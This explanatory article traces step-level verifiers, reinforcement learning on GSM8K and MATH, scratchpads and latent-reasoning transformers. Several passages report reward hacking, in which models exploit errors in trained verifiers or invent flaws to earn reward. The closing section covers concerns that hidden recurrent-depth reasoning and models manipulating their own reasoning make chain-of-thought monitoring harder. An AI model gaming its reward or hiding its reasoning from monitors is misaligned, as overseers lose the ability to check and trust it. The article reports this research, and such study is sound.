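Labelling solutions by their final answer takes little work, but it marks solutions like B as correct. The alternative is to have people check each step. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared these approaches on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. For their step-level verifier, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect.

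The table shows two error rates. The last column gives the share of solutions with at least one wrong step, counting only problems where the final answer was right. Each method chose among 96 solutions per problem.

| Generator's training | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers (%) | Flawed reasoning behind right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
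| Human-written solutions | Verifier trained on final answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Verifier trained on steps | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Verifier trained on final answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |

The two verifiers performed about equally well. The gap in flawed reasoning is within the noise, since each figure comes from 200 problems and raters often disagreed. Oddly, the predictions of the verifier trained on final answers matched the human labels for steps better than the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be peculiar to GSM8K. The generator's training made a clear difference. When it was trained on its own solutions, filtered only by final answer, it produced far more right answers with wrong reasoning.

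Checking individual steps helped on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to MATH, a dataset of competition problems. Their verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities, so one bad step can give the whole solution a low score. For example, three steps rated 0.98, 0.97 and 0.10 give a score of 0.095. With GPT-4 as the base model, the verifier selected a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, clearly more than either a majority vote or a verifier trained on final answers.

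Those two verifiers had different training data, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. Training on step labels again worked better. Part of the advantage came from solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning, which are marked correct when only the final answer is checked. When a large verifier labelled whole solutions and marked these as incorrect, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

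A later theoretical result suggests the gap isn't inevitable. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes is harder by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. That factor can still be large in practice.

### From choosing solutions to training the model

Cobbe's verifier chose among solutions without changing the model that generated them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several outputs, each gets a reward, and training changes the model to make the highly rewarded ones more likely. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the recent progress of reasoning models came from training in which a program checks each answer and returns the reward.

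*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) describes a simple version for GSM8K. The model writes eight solutions to a problem. Each gets 1 point for a matching final answer and 0.1 for the right format, and the program then standardises the rewards within the group:

standardised reward = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight are right and all have the correct format, the right ones each get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

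This kind of reward involves no trained verifier, and the Chinese company DeepSeek chose it for that reason for its 2025 reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that trained reward models, whether they score outcomes or steps, are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its reward. Cobbe's group saw the same weakness beyond 400 samples, but it is worse in training, which steers the model towards the errors.

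Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that checking final answers doesn't work for grading proofs, and that a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. They therefore returned to trained verifiers. Mathematicians graded proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a model learned to list the flaws in a proof and predict its grade. This model could get full reward by predicting the right grade and inventing the flaws, so the researchers trained another model to check its criticisms. The verifier's grade then served as the reward for the model that generated proofs.

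At test time, the system started with 64 proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones until a proof passed every check, for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Better verifiers reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers medical and scientific questions, where no program can check the answer. Models trained against a weak verifier improved much more on that verifier's scores than on those of a stronger panel of judges. With a verifier that agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the gap was smaller but persisted throughout training.

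### Where GSM8K stands now

GSM8K no longer separates the best models. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) reported that leading models score about 95% and that some developers had stopped reporting GSM8K scores. They also found a higher rate of faulty questions than Cobbe's 1.7%. They removed 26 of 300 test problems and corrected the answer to another, 9% in total, though elsewhere they give the error rate as 5%. In one faulty problem, a farmer has ten stalls in the first sentence and twenty in the next.

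About half of the models' apparent mistakes came from such faults. On the 274 remaining problems, DeepSeek-R1 made one mistake and OpenAI's o1, at its highest setting, made two.

Contamination is another problem, since models may have seen the test questions in training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* presents GSM1k, a new set of problems matched to GSM8K in difficulty. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but many leading models showed little or no drop. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a contamination test flagged 21% to 78% of GSM8K samples for four small open models. It flagged no samples in a version with redefined arithmetic operators.

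Changing the original problems has given less clear results. In *ReasonAgain*, Yu and colleagues changed the numbers in the problems and GPT-4o's score fell from 93.7% to 75.7%, but 8 of the 100 GSM8K cases they checked by hand contained errors. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) questioned whether high GSM8K scores reflect real progress in reasoning. In their best-known test, adding an irrelevant detail to the problems cut GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.0%.

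*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated that test with GPT-4o and two Claude models, using newly generated details because the original ones were not public. The large drop appeared again, but it almost disappeared when the analysis included only questions whose details were clearly irrelevant. Only 117 of 945 questions met that condition, so the result is not very precise. Still, it suggests that the models were often making a reasonable guess about an ambiguous question.

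GSM8K is now also used as a quick training exercise for reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 91% by adjusting only 13 parameters, with a reward for matching the final answer. The starting score was 76% in one comparison and 88% in another, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers note that Qwen may have already been trained on similar problems. Thirteen parameters can't store much arithmetic, so the training probably brought out an ability the model already had.

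## Scratchpads: writing out a computation step by step

Cobbe's group had to pay people to write thousands of solutions, but for an algorithm such as long addition, a short program can print the steps for any number of examples without mistakes. A month after the verifier paper, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained language models on such step-by-step records, which they called scratchpads (*Show Your Work*, 2021).

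### The same depth for every question

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of blocks. Each block compares the tokens with one another, so a longer input adds work within each block. But the computation for each new token passes through every block only once, however hard the question is.

Nye and colleagues suspected that this partly explained two odd failures. GPT-3 struggled to add numbers of more than three digits when given only a few examples. Large models could also write a program that solved a task but then fail to predict the program's output.

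Researchers had worked on both problems before. In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever trained recurrent networks, which read a text piece by piece and carry a memory forward, to predict a program's output from its code. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Alex Graves modified the network so that it could learn how many internal steps to take before each output. Nye's group changed the text the transformer had to produce, without modifying the transformer.

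### Adding 29 and 57

For the sum 29 + 57, the model learns to write these lines between two markers:

```
2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0
2 + 5 , 6 C: 1
, 8 6 C: 0
0 8 6
```

The first line copies the problem and sets the carry, C, to 0. The model then adds the last digits, 9 + 7 = 16, so it writes 6, sets the carry to 1 and keeps the 2 and the 5 for later. Next it adds 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 and puts the 8 in front of the 6. The last line moves the final carry, 0, to the front. After the closing marker, the model gives the answer, 8 6. The spaces make each digit a separate token.

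Nye and colleagues had four reasons to expect scratchpads to help. A harder problem gets a longer scratchpad and therefore more computation. The model can reread a carry it has written, so it doesn't need to keep everything in its activations, the numbers inside the network. Writing results down should stop small errors from building up, because an internal value that is only roughly right becomes a definite digit. And people can read the scratchpad, see where the model goes wrong and improve the format.

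Extra computation alone probably isn't enough, since Wei later found that a row of dots didn't help an off-the-shelf model. The argument about errors also has a limit. If the model writes a carry of 0 after adding 9 and 7, it will then add 2 + 5 + 0 correctly and answer 76. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, describe this as a recurring pattern in which the steps after an early mistake tend to stay coherent and reinforce it.

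### Sums and polynomials

For addition, Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models trained with scratchpads could solve new sums of these lengths, while models trained to answer directly could not, even at a billion parameters. On sums with nine and ten digits, the direct models failed completely, but the scratchpad models improved steadily with size. As with Cobbe's 6-billion-parameter model, training on steps helped models that were probably too small to benefit from being prompted to write them.

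There is another possible explanation. A scratchpad gives the model much more to learn from than a bare answer does, so perhaps it just learned addition better. To test this, the researchers took models that had trained on scratchpads and trained them further to answer directly. These models did not do significantly better than models that had never seen a scratchpad. The extra training signal therefore doesn't seem to account for the whole gain, and the model apparently has to write the steps at the time it answers. (The test isn't airtight, since the further training may have erased some of what the scratchpads had taught.)

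The next task was to evaluate polynomials of degree three or less. For −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the scratchpad lists the values of the three terms, −7, 7 and 5, and then the total, 5. Computing a single term can still take several steps that the scratchpad doesn't show. For 4x³ at x = 6, the model has to do three multiplications before it writes 864.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for polynomials and for a set of small, automatically generated Python programs.

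| Task | Method | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | Few-shot prompting | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| Polynomials | Fine-tuning | 31.8 | 50.7 |
| Generated Python programs | Few-shot prompting | 11 | 26.5 |
| Generated Python programs | Fine-tuning | 20 | 41.5 |

The scratchpad roughly doubled the few-shot scores, but fine-tuning still worked much better on polynomials. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,000 polynomials scored higher answering directly than a prompted 137-billion-parameter model did with a scratchpad.

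### Execution traces

Someone has to design a new scratchpad format for every algorithm, which Nye and colleagues considered a drawback. A programming language gets around this, because one format covers every program. Here is a small program of the kind they generated:

```
def f(v0):
    v1 = 2
    while v1 > 0:
        v0 *= 2
        v1 -= 1
    return v0
```

The loop runs twice and doubles v0 each time, so f(6) is 24. The scratchpad for this problem is an execution trace, a list of the lines in the order the computer runs them, with the values of the variables after each one:

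| Line | v0 | v1 |
|---|---|---|
| `v1 = 2` | 6 | 2 |
| `while v1 > 0` | 6 | 2 |
| `v0 *= 2` | 12 | 2 |
| `v1 -= 1` | 12 | 1 |
| `while v1 > 0` | 12 | 1 |
| `v0 *= 2` | 24 | 1 |
| `v1 -= 1` | 24 | 0 |
| `while v1 > 0` | 24 | 0 |
| `return v0` | output = 24 | |

The few-shot score of 26.5% on these programs depends on a relaxed scoring rule. The prompt showed three complete traces, each ending with the result under the name "output", but the model kept naming it v0, so Nye and colleagues scored the value of v0 instead. Under the original rule, the score would have been roughly zero.

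The harder test used MBPP, a collection of 1,000 short programming tasks with human-written solutions and three test cases each. A model got credit for a task only if it correctly predicted the output for all three cases. The test included only the 212 of 500 test tasks whose traces fit into the 512 tokens the model could write.

| Training data | Direct answer, tasks (%) | Scratchpad, tasks (%) | Direct answer, single cases (%) | Scratchpad, single cases (%) |
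|---|---|---|---|---|
| 374 MBPP tasks | 10.3 | 5.1 | 22.0 | 24.6 |
| The same, plus programs written by the model | 5.1 | 17.3 | 12.3 | 35.5 |
| The same, plus two larger datasets | – | 26.6 | – | 46.0 |

When trained only on the original tasks, the scratchpad model scored lower than the direct model. The researchers then had the 137-billion-parameter model write 80 candidate solutions for each training task, threw out those that crashed, and ran the rest to record their traces. This added 17,000 programs to the training data. Many of them presumably didn't solve the task, but unlike a faulty human rationale, the trace of a wrong program is still a correct record of what that program does. With the added data, the scratchpad model's score more than tripled, while the direct model's fell by half.

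The larger datasets were about 670,000 traces of programs submitted to coding sites and 9 million examples of a single line of Python changing some variables. Nye and colleagues report no direct-answer result with this data, so it is unknown how much of the final gain the direct model would also have made with it. The 212 tasks also favor the scratchpad model because they exclude tasks with longer traces. If the best scratchpad model failed all the excluded tasks, it would score about 11% on the full 500.

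Each case has exactly one correct trace, so it is unusually easy to check whether the written steps lead to the answer. With the least training data, the scratchpad model predicted 24.6% of the outputs correctly but only 6.7% of the traces, so nearly three quarters of its correct outputs followed a faulty trace. With the most data, it predicted 46.0% of the outputs and 41.9% of the traces correctly, and only about one in eleven correct outputs followed a faulty trace.

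Training on traces also made the model worse at writing programs. The best tracing model could write a working program within 80 attempts for 54% of MBPP tasks, down from 62% before this training.

### How close this came to prompting

The few-shot experiments in the first table were already close to chain-of-thought prompting, because the prompt contained three or four worked examples and the model had no training on the steps. Nye's model had 137 billion parameters, as many as the largest LaMDA in Wei's experiments. Maarten Bosma of Google worked on both papers.

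Nye's group didn't try scratchpads on problems written in ordinary language. In their tasks, the question already specifies the calculation, and the scratchpad only carries it out. The cafeteria problem in Wei's paper first requires the model to work out that using apples for lunch means subtraction, and no interpreter can print the steps for that. A chain of thought can also be worded in many acceptable ways, which makes it harder to check than a trace but more forgiving, since a correct value counts as correct whatever the model calls it.

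### What a transformer can compute with and without steps

Nye and colleagues noted that a transformer's computation grows with the square of the input length, so it can't perfectly simulate an algorithm whose running time grows faster than that. They weren't sure that this mattered in practice, because a large model might memorise the answers for all inputs up to some size.

Later theorems made the limits more precise. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer that answers directly, and whose internal numbers have limited precision, can solve only problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), they proved that intermediate steps extend this range. If the number of steps can grow in proportion to the input's length, a slightly generalised transformer can track the order of five objects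 through any series of swaps by writing down the new order after each one. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no such transformer can do this for series of every length when it answers directly. With a polynomial number of steps, these transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

These theorems don't explain the addition results, though. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can add two numbers of any length, so a suitable transformer could in principle do it without a scratchpad. The theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, not whether training will produce that setting. Nye's direct models failed because training didn't produce weights that could do the addition.

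The same gap shows up with longer inputs. A model that had learned the long-addition procedure should be able to add numbers of any length, but Nye's group tested only one or two digits beyond the training range. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Cem Anil and colleagues, some of them from Nye's team, found that fine-tuning on short problems generalised poorly to longer ones, however large the model. Putting scratchpad examples in the prompt of a large pretrained model worked much better. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Yongchao Zhou and colleagues got transformers trained on sums of up to 40 digits to add 100-digit numbers by reversing the digits and labelling their positions, but success depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the training data.

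### Learning to use the scratchpad

Nye and colleagues proposed using reinforcement learning to train models without example scratchpads. The model would receive a reward for each correct answer, inversely proportional to the number of scratchpad tokens it used. They hoped the skill would transfer, so that a model could use what it had learned about long addition when evaluating a polynomial.

This is close to how companies now train reasoning models, which often learn from automatic checks of their answers. OpenAI says its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, dates the first convincing results to mid-2023, when pretrained models began to form their own chains of thought.

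A reasoning model's steps look quite different from those in Nye's scratchpads. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of finding two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21. A reasoning model might try 5 and 5, notice that their product is 25, then try 3 and 7. The 2021 training scratchpads contain no wrong attempts, because the program that generates them doesn't make any. A model that learns only from such examples gets no practice in recovering from a wrong carry.

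Pachocki also says that OpenAI tries to reward only the outcome, without grading the reasoning text, a rule that Nye's group didn't have. The idea is that a model then has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its chain of thought, so people can monitor the text for them. Readable mistakes, the fourth of Nye's reasons, then serve a much more important purpose than improving the format for long addition.

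### Steps that never become text

Graves's approach was instead to let the network do more computation before it writes anything. In a looped transformer, or transformer with recurrent depth, the hidden state (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network) goes through the same blocks more than once. Raschka describes a small 2026 model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs its 22 blocks twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-block model with only 22 blocks of stored weights, but it uses about as much computation as an ordinary 44-block model.

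The number of loops can also vary. The Universal Transformer of 2018 calculates a halting probability for each token after every loop and stops processing the token once the sum of these probabilities passes a threshold. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model with random numbers of loops so that users could choose the number when they ran it. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the benefit mostly levelled off after about eight loops, whereas GSM8K scores kept improving with more. The model could also write out a chain of thought.

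*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) addresses the problem that Nye's reinforcement-learning proposal was meant to solve. Its models learn continuous chains of thought, made of hidden states instead of words, without supervision of the intermediate steps. Models without any intermediate computation failed on a task that involved determining whether one point in a network can be reached from another.

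Such designs became a public controversy in September 2026. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a technique that improved the model's performance would also make less of its reasoning visible. The technique was recurrent depth. The biggest concern for Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was that companies would scale up the hidden part until models reasoned almost entirely without text, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that other researchers shared this worry about the precedent, even if Astra itself was no harder to monitor.

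Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the longest series of operations that a model can carry out before it has to write something down. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model with at most twice GPT-4's depth probably still has to write out much of its reasoning. Two passes through a stack of blocks would fit that figure, but so would one pass through a stack with twice as many ordinary blocks. Raschka thinks it's highly likely that Astra uses some looping, though OpenAI hadn't confirmed it.

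A cap on depth only helps if hidden states can't pass from the top of the stack back to the bottom when the model starts on the next token. Raschka describes an August 2026 design, the full-bandwidth transformer, that passes them back in this way. The hidden computation can continue from token to token, so its depth grows with the length of the output. In a base model with a billion parameters, the design shortened the written reasoning on maths problems without reducing accuracy, but this effect disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions.

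OpenAI's safety evaluation found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because the written reasoning was shorter and less informative. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Greenblatt said that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". Neither report shows that looping is the cause. Raschka points out that stronger models usually need fewer tokens anyway. For example, Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results.

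Pachocki blames other changes for the decline. Reasoning models now mix their thinking with messages and tool use, which OpenAI does have to supervise, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining has also made them much smarter without written reasoning, and that would reduce the need for a scratchpad even in an ordinary transformer.
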